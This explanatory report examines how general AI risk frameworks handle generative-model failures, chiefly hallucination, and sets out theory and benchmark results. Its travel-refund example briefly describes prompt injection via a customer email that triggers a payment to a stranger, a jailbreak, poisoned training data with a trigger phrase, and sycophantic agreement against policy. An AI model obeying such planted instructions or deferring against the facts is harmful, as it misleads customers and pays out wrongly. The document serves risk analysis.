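# Hallucination, prompt injection and other generative-AI risks that general risk frameworks leave underspecified

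## What generative models changed and what a risk framework asks

Generative artificial intelligence is software that produces new text, images, audio or computer code in response to a request. The best-known kind is the large language model, which underlies ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Companies use language models to answer customers, summarise contracts and write software, and increasingly to carry out tasks such as booking a trip or paying an invoice. Most large organisations already had procedures for managing the risks of software and statistical models, but those procedures were developed for programs with a defined job. Language models fail in some ways that the procedures describe loosely or leave out, such as stating falsehoods in fluent prose or following instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page.

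### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, an estimate of how likely each one is to come next. After "Your refund will arrive within" it might give "seven" a probability of 0.3, "five" 0.2 and "banana" almost nothing. Software picks one token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again, until the model produces a token that marks the end of the answer. This is next-token prediction. For a prompt c and an answer made of tokens x₁ to xₙ, the probability of the whole answer is the product of the steps:

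P(answer | c) = P(x₁ | c) × P(x₂ | c, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | c, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

A true answer and a false one go through the same arithmetic.

The probabilities come from training. In the first stage, pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. After each prediction, they adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to give the token that came next in the text a higher probability. A pretrained model continues text plausibly but makes a poor assistant, because it may well follow a question with more questions. Developers therefore train it further on human feedback. Usually, people compare pairs of answers and mark the better one, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers adjust the language model until its answers score well with the second model. Many developers also train on problems that a program can check, such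 as mathematics and coding. The resulting system answers in a helpful tone and refuses some requests.

A model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, including during conversations. Anything a company wants the model to take into account must therefore go into the context window, the single sequence of text that the model reads before it answers. This sequence contains the operator's instructions, the user's messages and any documents. Developers mark the source of each part and train the model to give some parts more weight, but because this weighting is learned, the model can depart from it.

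Few companies could fit all their documents into that window, and most would not want to pay for it. The common workaround is retrieval, in which software searches the company's documents for passages that seem relevant to a question and places them in the context window for the model to use. The model still writes the answer one token at a time, and it can misstate a passage or fail to use it.

An agent is a language model connected to tools it can use to act, such as e-mail, a browser or a payment system. The developer describes each tool in the context window. When the model writes a request in the right format, ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the window, and the model continues from there. This loop can run for many steps with nobody watching.

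### From credit scores to open-ended text

By comparison, a credit-scoring model takes a fixed set of facts about an applicant, such as income, debts and payment history, and returns one number, the estimated probability of default. Banks worked out much of their practice for systems of this sort. A few years later the bank knows who defaulted. If the model gave each of 1,000 borrowers a 5% chance of default, about 50 should have defaulted. If 120 did, the bank would have good reason to think the model was wrong, and some idea by how much.

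The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which three American banking agencies issued in April 2026, defines a model as a complex quantitative method that processes input data into quantitative estimates. One of the main ways to validate a model is to compare its estimates with what later happened. *Recursive Governance* (2026), a paper on risk in systems built from agents, adds that a bank can know a scorecard's inputs, workings and outputs on the day it registers the model.

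A language model takes any text and returns any text. Two correct replies to a customer may not have a sentence in common, and a reply can be right for four sentences and wrong in the fifth. Often, no later event shows whether an answer was right. For example, a traveller who gets bad advice about a fare rule may pay up and never write again. The same model may draft legal letters for one customer and tutor children for another, and its developer cannot test it against the policies of every company that deploys it. These deployers mostly cannot inspect its training. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), already warned that deployers of a pre-trained model may not recognise that their own use carries risks different from those its developer perceived.

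*AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) identifies a mostly unstated assumption in the 2011 bank guidance that a validated model gives stable outputs between periodic reviews. The paper argues that agents break this assumption because their developers keep retraining them. That seems right but too narrow. A language model that nobody has retrained can still answer the same question differently the next day, because it chooses tokens randomly or because a colleague edited a policy page overnight. *Recursive Governance* gives a fuller account by counting the document collection, the tools, the software that coordinates them and the random sampling as parts of the system the bank is running.

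The contrast has limits. Credit models also become outdated, and the agencies expect banks to monitor them for it. A company can also give a language model a narrow job, such as sorting e-mails into ten categories, where every answer is right or wrong and the old validation methods work fairly well. The problems grow as the output becomes less constrained and the system gains more power to act on it.

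The agencies drew a similar line in a footnote to the April guidance, which excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leaves banks to settle the controls for such systems through their existing governance. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced the changes in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) and also withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models. In November 2026 the OCC (2026) issued a separate framework for its examiners on banks' use of "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI, in areas including credit decisions, payments and customer service. The National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* describes it as creating no new requirements, so for now banks have a guide to the questions examiners may raise but no dedicated rules.

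### The refund assistant

Suppose a travel company uses a language model for customer service. This refund assistant answers questions from the company's policy pages, reads customers' e-mails and can issue refunds. A customer writes that the airline has cancelled her flight and asks for a refund. Software finds the relevant policy pages and places them in the model's context window with the company's instructions and her e-mail. The model drafts a reply and, if the policy seems to allow a refund, also sends a request to the payment system, which pays the customer.

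A good deal can go wrong here:

- The assistant promises a 90-day refund right that appears on no policy page (hallucination).
- An e-mail contains a line telling the assistant to refund the full fare to a stranger's card, and it does so (prompt injection).
- A user coaxes it into explaining how to forge a medical certificate, which its developer trained it to refuse (a jailbreak).
- It prints a private person's telephone number that happened to be in its training data (memorised data).
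- Somebody has planted text in the training data so that a certain phrase makes the assistant misbehave (poisoned data).
- The company downloads a model or a software add-on that an outsider has tampered with (an untrusted component).
- A customer insists that his ticket was refundable, and the assistant agrees with him against the plain wording of the policy (sycophancy).
- The employee who should check large refunds approves them unread, because the assistant is usually right (over-reliance).
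- Many travel companies run the same model and give their customers the same wrong answer in much the same words (uniform output).

Some of these risks resemble problems companies have dealt with for decades, such as fraudulent e-mails, careless checking and bad suppliers. But with the refund tool, an invented policy that would only be a wrong sentence in a chat-only system can become a payment before anyone has read it.

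### What a risk framework asks of an organisation

A general risk framework is guidance, a standard or a law that sets out how to manage all kinds of AI risk. The terms vary, but an organisation that follows one broadly identifies a risk, estimates how likely it is and how much harm it would do, assigns it to an owner, chooses a control, and checks that the control works.

The estimate is where the mathematics comes in, such as it is. NIST defines risk as a composite measure of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. It prescribes no formula, but the simplest composite is a product:

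expected loss = number of cases × probability of the event per case × loss per event

Suppose the refund assistant handles 50,000 conversations a month, pays out wrongly in one of every thousand, and loses $200 each time. The expected loss is 50,000 × 0.001 × $200, or $10,000 a month. The head of customer service, who owns the risk, might require a person to approve any refund above $100. If that stops four in five wrongful payments, all of the same size, it saves $8,000 a month and leaves an expected loss of $2,000. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), the framework's chapter on these ideas, calls this remainder the residual risk. The company then has to decide whether to accept it, and to audit a sample of conversations to check whether the control stops four in five wrongful payments.

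NIST leaves each organisation to decide how much risk it is ready to bear. It calls this readiness risk tolerance, which depends on the organisation, its sector and the law. NIST advises against trying to eliminate every risk, since organisations that try tend to spend their effort in the wrong places. But where a system presents an unacceptable level of risk, NIST says development and deployment should stop safely until the organisation can manage it. The advice to stop matters because multiplying the probability of a loss by its size can make a catastrophic risk look small. For example, a one-in-a-million chance of losing $10 billion is an expected loss of $10,000.

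A risk framework depends on someone being able to supply the numbers. A wrongful refund shows up in the accounts, but an invented baggage rule can be found only if someone who knows the rules reads the transcript, so the company may not know whether its error rate is one in a thousand or one in twenty. NIST concedes that poorly defined or poorly understood risks are hard to measure, and adds that the lack of a measurement does not show the risk to be either high or low. That is sound advice, but the owner of the risk still has no figure to enter.

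### The three main frameworks

Three documents dominate the field, and a travel company that sells in Europe and America could easily find itself working with all of them.

The NIST AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary guidance for organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI. It has four functions: Govern (set policies, responsibilities and a culture of managing risk), Map (establish the context and identify the risks), Measure (assess and track them) and Manage (decide which to treat, and treat them). NIST released it on 26 January 2023, eight weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so most of the drafting was done before language models reached the wider public. NIST added a supplement on generative AI in July 2024, and its *AI Risk Management Framework* page now carries a notice that the agency is revising the original. The web edition of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk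 Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) records that the White House, in a July 2025 plan, told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from the framework.

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for an AI management system, the policies, roles and routines through which an organisation governs its use of AI. It applies to organisations of any size that provide or use products or services with AI in them (ISO/IEC, 2023). An organisation can hire an accredited body to certify that it conforms. According to Danish Standards' *ISO/IEC 42001* page, the standard deals with the organisation as a whole rather than the details of specific applications. A certificate would therefore show that the travel company has a process for assessing its refund assistant, but would give little evidence of how often the assistant invents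 a policy.

The EU AI Act is binding law and has been in force since August 2024. It sorts AI systems into prohibited, high-risk, limited-risk and minimal-risk uses, mainly by their intended purpose, and sets separate duties for the companies that provide a system and those that deploy it. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026), which compares the three documents, notes that assessing a person's creditworthiness is on the high-risk list. The refund assistant probably belongs in the limited-risk tier, where the duties mostly concern transparency. The high-risk duties were due in August 2026, but in May 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to August 2028 for AI inside products that other EU safety law already covers.

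None of the three was written specifically for the refund assistant, and their generality lets a company run one process for its credit models, cameras and chatbots. It is less clear whether that process works for the chatbots. NIST itself has doubts about incident response. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* quotes the agency's warning, in a report on a workshop with more than 400 participants, that procedures built for conventional software may prove incomplete for AI. An organisation can quickly add "hallucination" or "prompt injection" to its list of risks. Which of the later steps, from estimating the risk to checking the control, are hard to carry out for these failures, and what have standards bodies, regulators and deployers managed to do about it?

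## Why language models state falsehoods

A hallucination is fluent output that is false, contradicts the material supplied to the model, or contradicts itself. The refund assistant hallucinates when it promises a 90-day refund right that is not on any policy page.

### Three kinds of hallucination

Some hallucinations are false claims about the world, as when the assistant tells a customer that an airport has a railway station when it has none. Others are unfaithful to a document in the context window. If the policy page allows 14 days to cancel and the assistant writes 30, the reply is unfaithful, even if the company has since changed the limit to 30 without updating the page. A reply can also contradict itself, for example by calling a ticket refundable in one sentence and non-refundable in another, which a reader can catch without knowing anything about the ticket.

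*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a common two-way split. It calls a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the user's prompt and extrinsic if it contradicts the training data or the outside world.

The term "hallucination" is disputed. In the 2024 generative AI supplement to its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, NIST prefers "confabulation", which it applies to false content presented confidently and to output that departs from the prompt or contradicts earlier statements. NIST notes in a footnote that some commenters objected to "hallucination" and "fabrication" because the words attribute human characteristics to software. "Confabulation" is not obviously better, since psychiatrists use it for patients who fill gaps in their memory with invented events.

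Some researchers use NIST's term "confabulation" more narrowly than NIST does. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper, defines a confabulation as an answer that a model gives without enough knowledge to support it, and that tends to change from one run to the next. A company that used NIST's definition but tested its assistant with methods from this line of research could miss the falsehoods that the assistant repeats consistently.

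### Errors that start in pretraining

Language models reproduce some of the many errors in their training text. But Kalai and colleagues, three of them then at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech, argue that a model would still state falsehoods even if its pretraining text had no errors. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature* in April, is a peer-reviewed version of the argument.

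Their proof turns the problem of writing into a problem of judging. Imagine a test made of plausible statements. Half are true statements drawn from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random, and the task is to sort them. The researchers call this test Is-It-Valid. Any language model can take it, because a model gives every text a probability: software can count a statement as valid if its probability is above some cutoff and as an error if it is not. The theorem links the model's mistakes on this test to the falsehoods it produces when it writes:

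err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ

- err is the probability that a text the model generates contains an error.
- err_iiv is the share of the Is-It-Valid test that the model gets wrong.
- |V| is the number of plausible texts that are valid, and |E| the number of plausible texts that contain an error. The cutoff on the test is 1/|E|.
- δ (delta) measures miscalibration. Take all the texts to which the model gives a probability above the cutoff, and add up those probabilities. Then add up the probabilities of the same texts in the training distribution. δ is the gap between the two totals.

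A model can fail the test in two ways. It can accept a false text by giving it a probability above 1/|E|. That text has a weight of only 1/(2|E|) on the test, so the mistake adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate when generating text as to its error rate on the test. The model can also reject true texts by giving each a probability at or below the 1/|E| cutoff. If the model is calibrated, all the texts at or below the cutoff still get about the same total probability as in the training distribution. The true ones can have a combined probability of at most |V|/|E|, so the rest must fall on false ones.

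Suppose a model must state the birthday of someone who does not appear in its training data, and it cannot abstain. One date is true and 364 are false, and the model gives each a probability of 1/365. That is just below the cutoff of 1/364, so the test classifies every date as an error and misclassifies the half of its examples that are true. So err_iiv is 1/2, δ is zero, and the theorem gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. The actual rate, 364/365, is almost identical.

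The bound would be useless if δ were large, but pretraining tends to make it small. If a model gave the texts above the cutoff too much or too little total probability, rescaling that probability would improve its predictions, and training keeps making such improvements. Kalai and colleagues compare a calibrated model to a weather forecaster whose average prediction of rain matches how often it rains. A model calibrated in this sense imitates its training text well, but the confidence it expresses in its answers may still be inaccurate.

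### Facts that appear once

A model can learn to tell correct grammar and spelling from incorrect because they follow patterns, but facts like birthdays follow no pattern. For such facts, Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound on the error rate from the singleton rate, which is the share of training examples that concern a fact stated exactly once in the training data.

If 20% of birthday facts appear only once in the training data, a pretrained model can be expected to get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose the training data contains 1,000 mentions of people's birthdays, and 200 of those concern someone whose birthday comes up only once. If any one of those 200 mentions were removed, the other 999 would not include that person. About one in five further mentions should therefore concern somebody new. A model that imitates the text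 will state a date for that person too, and the date will nearly always be wrong.

The full statement holds with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ sr − 2 / |E| − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ

Here sr is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples, ln is the natural logarithm, and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers for any question, which is 364 for birthdays. With a singleton rate of 20% and a billion examples, the floor is just under 19%, less δ. With a million examples it drops below 8%, so the floor is close to 20% only when the sample is very large. The researchers also show that a calibrated algorithm can keep its error rate down to roughly the singleton rate, so nobody could prove a much higher floor in this setting.

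The setting is quite artificial. It assumes that:

- the training data contains no errors;
- each fact has one correct answer and one way of writing it;
- the answers are random and independent, so that one person's birthday gives no clue to another's;
- the questions a model meets later come from the same distribution as those in training.

Kalai and colleagues expect real models to do worse than the floor where the training data contains errors, where people can phrase a fact in many ways, or where users ask different questions from those in the training data. The independence assumption could make the floor too high, because many real facts are partly predictable. A model can often guess a stranger's nationality from a surname, for example. Still, Kalai and colleagues cite follow-up experiments by Miao and Kearns that largely support the predicted relationship between hallucinations, singletons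 and calibration.

Rare facts do not explain every falsehood. Titles of books and articles tend to appear many times, on publishers' pages, in CVs and in other works' references, so few should appear only once in the training data. Yet invented references have been among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. A model can also make errors because it represents a problem badly. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials when asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. It processes the word as four tokens (D, EEP, SEE and K) rather than letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled out the word and correctly counted one D.

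The refund assistant's more basic problem is that a small company's baggage rules may not be in the training data. Retrieval can supply them, but if the search finds nothing useful, the model may well generate a plausible rule that the company doesn't have.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Developers train models further after pretraining, partly to stop them from stating falsehoods, and hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models. Kalai and colleagues' second claim is that the problem persists because most benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models, reward guessing. These benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining, which means declining to answer because the model is not sure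 enough. For example, a model that guesses a person's birthday at random has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, but no chance if it abstains.

OpenAI's summary of the research, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered almost every question and got 24% right and 75% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of the questions and got 22% right and 26% wrong. A leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy would put o4-mini first, although it made almost three times as many errors.

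The researchers reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer with factual errors. They conclude that adding a few specialised hallucination tests will not help much while the main leaderboards keep rewarding guesses.

It is trivial to prove that this scoring rewards guessing, as the paper acknowledges. It is harder to show that this keeps real models hallucinating. OpenAI concedes that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. The effect depends on developers choosing their data, methods and models by benchmark scores, which is plausible given how prominently they publish them. But the paper includes no experiment comparing the same model trained under two scoring rules, so it is unclear how much of the problem the scoring explains.

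### When answering should pay

The proposed remedy is to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. Choose a confidence threshold t between 0 and 1. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If a model has a probability q of being right, its expected score from answering is

q − (1 − q) × t / (1 − t)

Abstaining scores zero, so answering is better only if its expected score is positive. Multiplying that score by 1 − t gives q(1 − t) − (1 − q)t, which simplifies to q − t. Answering is therefore better exactly when q is greater than t.

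For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. A model that is 80% likely to be right can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points from answering, so it should answer. At 70% it can expect 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 and should abstain, and at exactly 75% the two choices are equal. (The 2025 preprint gives the penalty for this case as 2, which is a slip. The *Nature* version has 3.)

Kalai and colleagues tested the idea in February 2026 on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They used a simple safeguard: the model answers each question twice and abstains if the answers disagree. This reduced Gemini's accuracy from 71% to 61%, so adopting it would lower the model's score on an ordinary leaderboard. When the question stated the scoring, with the equivalent of a one-point penalty for errors, the safeguard raised Gemini's average score from 0.46 to 0.55 and also helped the other three models.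 With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, worse than if they had declined every question, even though the instructions stated the penalties.

Real customers don't state a penalty for wrong answers when they ask about their luggage, but the travel company could set one. Suppose a correct answer saves the company $5 of staff time, a wrong one costs it $45, and passing the question to an employee has no net cost. The penalty is then 9 times the reward, so the model should answer only if its chance of being right is above 0.9. Applying that threshold is harder, because the company needs a usable estimate of how likely each answer is to be right, and the model's own probabilities may not be reliable enough. When OpenAI tested GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, the pretrained model's probabilities closely matched how often it was right, but the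 match was worse after further training.

### What researchers have found inside models

Interpretability researchers, who study a model's internal computations, have found signs that something inside a model distinguishes the questions it can answer from those it cannot. In 2025 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, reported that one of its models tends to decline a question by default unless it recognises a name. On this account, a hallucination can occur when a name is familiar enough to suppress the refusal but the model has few facts to go with it.

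Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, tested ten smaller models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on a broader range of unanswerable questions. Some questions had no definitive answer, some came with a passage that did not contain the answer, and others required several steps of reasoning across a set of documents from which the researchers had removed one.

The researchers compared the raw scores behind a model's probabilities for its first token. They took the highest score among tokens that could begin an ordinary answer and subtracted the highest score among tokens that could begin an abstention, such as "I don't know". If the difference is zero or more, the model leans towards answering. This measure matched whether the models then answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases.

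The number was usually lower for unanswerable questions, so the models carried information about which questions they could not answer. In a randomly chosen pair of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the answerable one has the higher number about 81% of the time on average. The models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst.

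To find out which parts of a model produce this result, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each component. They trained the gates to separate the two types of question, first while pushing them all towards fully open and then while pushing them towards closed. Components whose gates resisted the pressure mattered to the decision, and these made up about 5% of the total in the median model. Those that promote answering tend to act in the earlier layers, where their effects accumulate, while those that promote abstention come later and are often too weak to reverse the decision.

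When the researchers amplified the answer-promoting components tenfold, the models almost stopped abstaining on questions they could answer. But amplifying the abstention-promoting components even a thousandfold barely reduced the number of unanswerable questions that the models answered. The researchers got better results by training a small separate program on the components' activity to decide whether to answer or abstain. It was right 12.2 percentage points more often than the models' own first-token preference.

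The researchers describe hallucination as a failure of control rather than of knowledge. That fits reasonably well with the singleton result, since a model can lack a fact, carry a signal that it lacks it, and answer anyway. But they selected questions that nobody could answer from the information given. An obscure birthday has an answer that the model has not learned, and the circuit may work differently for questions of that kind. The researchers reproduced the gains of their small program in models of up to 35 billion parameters, but it is unclear whether the pattern holds in the largest commercial models.

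*HalluSAE* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate patterns, in this case about 131,000. Some patterns were active when a model substituted a wrong number, and others when it replaced one name with another. If that finding holds up, a wrong refund amount and a wrong airline name may have partly different causes inside the same model.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

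Several mathematical papers claim that hallucination is inevitable in language models. They define hallucination differently, and much of the disagreement is about whether declining to answer counts as an error.

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, treat both the model and the truth as computable functions, meaning rules that a computer could carry out, and define a hallucination as any mismatch between the two. They show that no language model can learn every computable function, so a model used as a general problem solver will hallucinate somewhere. Since the real world is more complicated than their formal one, they conclude that real models must hallucinate too. The result is about the limits of what a model can get right, because the definition also counts "I don't know" as a hallucination whenever the true function gives another answer. A model that declined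 every question beyond those limits would therefore still count as hallucinating.

*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) strengthens the theorem by proving that there is a single set of acceptable answers on which every language model fails for infinitely many inputs, whatever its architecture, algorithm or training data. Those inputs can still make up a vanishingly small share of the questions people ask. As its title indicates, the paper argues overall that hallucinations can be rare enough not to matter in practice.

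Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) is closer to how developers build models. A model that gives every string some positive probability will occasionally produce a false one, and the paper derives a minimum rate at which this happens for any model that predicts its training text well. This minimum is an early version of the singleton bound. The paper left out prompts and abstention, which Kalai and Vempala added in later work with Nachum and Zhang. Even with these additions, the bound applies only as far as a model remains calibrated to its training text, and training after pretraining can make it less calibrated.

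The more recent *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) uses a theory in which an algorithm sees examples from an unknown "language", here just a set of strings, and must produce further strings from that set. A hallucination is a string from outside the set. For some collections of possible languages, an adversary who chooses the language and the order of the examples can prevent any given algorithm from ever producing a correct string. This is a worst-case result about collections constructed for the proof, and it doesn't estimate how often a model will hallucinate when asked about refunds.

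Kalai and colleagues reject the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, arguing that this is true only of base models, the models that pretraining produces. Their counterexample is a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It can give the chemical symbol for gold and work out 3 + 8, and it answers "I don't know" to everything else, so it never hallucinates. As their theorem requires, it is badly calibrated as a model of language, because it outputs "I don't know" far more often than the phrase appears in ordinary text. OpenAI adds that a model can need less ability to recognize its limits than to answer correctly. A small model with no ability in Māori can decline a question in Māori, whereas one with some ability has to estimate how confident to be.

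The reply seems right, because none of these theorems implies that a model must state falsehoods if it is allowed to abstain and abstaining does not count as an error. But the counterexample is useless for most of what people want from a language model, and a model can avoid errors much more easily by declining almost every question than by declining only those it would get wrong. The travel company would have to test its refund assistant to find what share of questions the assistant must decline to keep its wrong answers below, say, one in a thousand, because none of these proofs gives that share.

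## Measuring and reducing hallucination

To estimate a hallucination rate, a tester asks a model a set of questions, judges each answer and divides the number of false answers by some total. The result depends heavily on which questions the tester picks, whether the model may look things up, how the tester treats "I don't know", who judges the answers and which total the tester divides by. On a single test, the same model can have a hallucination rate of 26%, 33% or 54%.

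### One set of answers, several rates

Those three rates are for GPT-5-thinking-mini in OpenAI's SimpleQA comparison. It abstained on 52% of the questions, while the older o4-mini abstained on 1%. Kalai and colleagues took the figures from the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI's report on its tests of the model.

| Measure | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right, out of all questions (accuracy) | 22% | 24% |
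| Wrong, out of all questions | 26% | 75% |
| Wrong, out of the questions it answered | 54% | 76% |
| Wrong, out of the questions it did not get right | 33% | 99% |
| Score, with one point lost per error | −4 | −51 |

o4-mini is slightly ahead on accuracy but well behind on every other measure. The three error rates measure different things. A customer-service manager may want to know how many customers will hear something false, which depends on the share of all questions answered wrongly. A customer who already has an answer cares about the share of given answers that are wrong. The last rate is how often a model makes up an answer when it lacks the right one, which o4-mini nearly always does.

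The scores in the bottom row are 22 − 26 and 24 − 75. Both are below zero, so either model would have scored higher by declining every question. If the travel company considers a wrong answer nine times as harmful as a right one is useful, the scores fall to −212 and −651.

SimpleQA's makers chose its questions because models found them hard, so these results do not mean that three quarters of o4-mini's answers to users were false.

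### Closed-book tests

In a closed-book test, the model answers from its parameters alone, without documents or a search engine. OpenAI's *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced SimpleQA, a closed-book test of 4,326 questions with short, checkable answers, such as an artist's birth date. OpenAI kept the answers short because a long one can contain dozens of claims. The paper leaves open whether a model that improves on short answers also becomes more accurate in long ones.

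In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found wrong answers in SimpleQA's answer key and many near-duplicate questions, including 119 about when Colombian municipalities were founded. The researchers, who work at Google, cut the set to 1,000 questions and recorded how each step changed the score of Gemini 2.5 Pro. When they accepted a range of values for numerical questions, its score rose from 56.5 to 58.4, although the questions stayed the same. They then dropped 73 questions that all the leading models could answer, to leave developers more room to improve, and the score fell to 55.6. That was still the highest score of any model they tested in September 2025.

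These scores are F1 scores, which combine accuracy with the share of attempted questions that the model gets right:

F1 = 2 × right answers / (all questions + questions attempted)

F1 penalises guessing only mildly. A guess raises the expected score if its chance of being right is more than half the current F1. A model with an F1 of 55.6% therefore gains by guessing even when it is only 28% sure, so a high F1 is weak evidence that a model will suit a company that wants answers only when the model is more than 90% sure.

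*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), from Google, describes four tests, including a newer closed-book test called FACTS Parametric. Its 2,104 questions reflect what people search for and have answers in Wikipedia. The researchers kept only questions that five openly available models had all failed. In December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro got 76.4% right, GPT-5 55.8% and Claude Opus 4.5 30.6%. By March 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had reached 78.93%, according to The Aggregate Digest, a newsletter.

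### A test that penalises wrong answers

AA-Omniscience comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 expert-level questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software. A program writes the questions from authoritative sources and filters out the ambiguous and easy ones. The instructions tell each model to answer only if it is confident. The main score is

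index = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

Partly correct answers and abstentions both count as zero. The index runs from −100 to 100, and answering raises the expected score when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. The company also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions that the model did not get fully right. The 99% for o4-mini in the comparison above is this rate, not the share of all its answers that are false.

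When the benchmark launched in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have come fourth. Claude Opus 4.1 led with 4.8, and The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* soon reported a new best score of 13. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding, visual puzzles* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had 33 points by late April 2026. GPT-5.5 answered more questions correctly than its competitors but came third with 20 because it was less likely to decline questions it couldn't answer.

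In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed the questions that had become too easy from *AA-Omniscience*, which lowered most models' scores. Even so, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54 on *AA-Omniscience v1.1* at the start of November, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46. Models have improved a lot within a year, and the change of questions hides some of that improvement.

The leading models reach their scores in different ways. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, so its score of 46 means it got about 22% of the questions wrong. Carbon scored 54 with a hallucination rate of 11%, which implies that it got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong. Under the travel company's penalty of nine points per error, Carbon would score about 18 and Fable 5.1 about −130. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but it was outside the top three overall, which means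 it got fewer than half of the questions right.

A travel company cannot choose a model for its refund assistant from this ranking alone. The questions test what a model remembers about law and medicine, but the assistant should answer from policy pages.

### Faithfulness to a document

FACTS Grounding tests a task closer to an assistant's job. According to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), it has 1,719 examples, each with a document of up to 32,000 tokens. The model must answer a request about the document at some length, using only that document. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 then judge the answer, which fails if either finds a single claim that the document does not support. An answer also fails if it avoids the request, because otherwise a model could score well with vague remarks.

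In December 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro led this test with 74.2%, ahead of GPT-5 at 69.6% and the newer Gemini 3 Pro at 69.0%. OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2%. The Aggregate Digest put GPT-5.2 first in March 2026 with 76.17%. So the best model failed on about a quarter of the answers even when given the right document.

Long answers can fail often even when few of their claims are unsupported, because one unsupported claim fails the whole answer. If an answer makes 20 claims and each has a 98.5% chance of being supported, independently of the others, the whole answer passes only 74% of the time. The error rate is then 1.5% per claim but 26% per answer, a difference of more than a factor of ten for the same text.

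The judges also make mistakes. Cheng and colleagues compared them with human raters on 320 answers, and the counts here are calculated from the published precision and recall figures. The raters found unsupported claims in 68 answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 33 of those and wrongly failed 42 of the other 252. GPT-5 caught 46 and wrongly failed 69. The human raters passed 79% of the answers, Flash 77% and GPT-5 64%. Flash's pass rate was close to the human rate largely because the 35 unsupported answers it missed nearly offset the 42 sound answers it failed.

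Changing the judge models can shift leaderboard scores as much as a new model does. The first version of FACTS Grounding used the same prompts with older judges, and its early leader, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 83.6%. One of those judges, Gemini 1.5 Pro, detected only 10 of the 68 faulty answers with the original judging instructions. Stricter judging probably explains much of the drop in scores since then.

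### Retrieval with citations

Retrieval is the most common control. To find relevant passages, the software usually converts each passage and the customer's question into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then picks the passages whose numbers are most similar to the question's. The model receives those passages with instructions to answer only from them and to cite the one behind each claim, so that a reader can check it.

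Each step can fail. The collection may contain last year's refund policy, or the search may return the rule for hotels when the customer asked about flights. The model can also misread a correct passage, or cite a real page that does not support its claim. This last error may be the most dangerous because the link makes the claim look checked.

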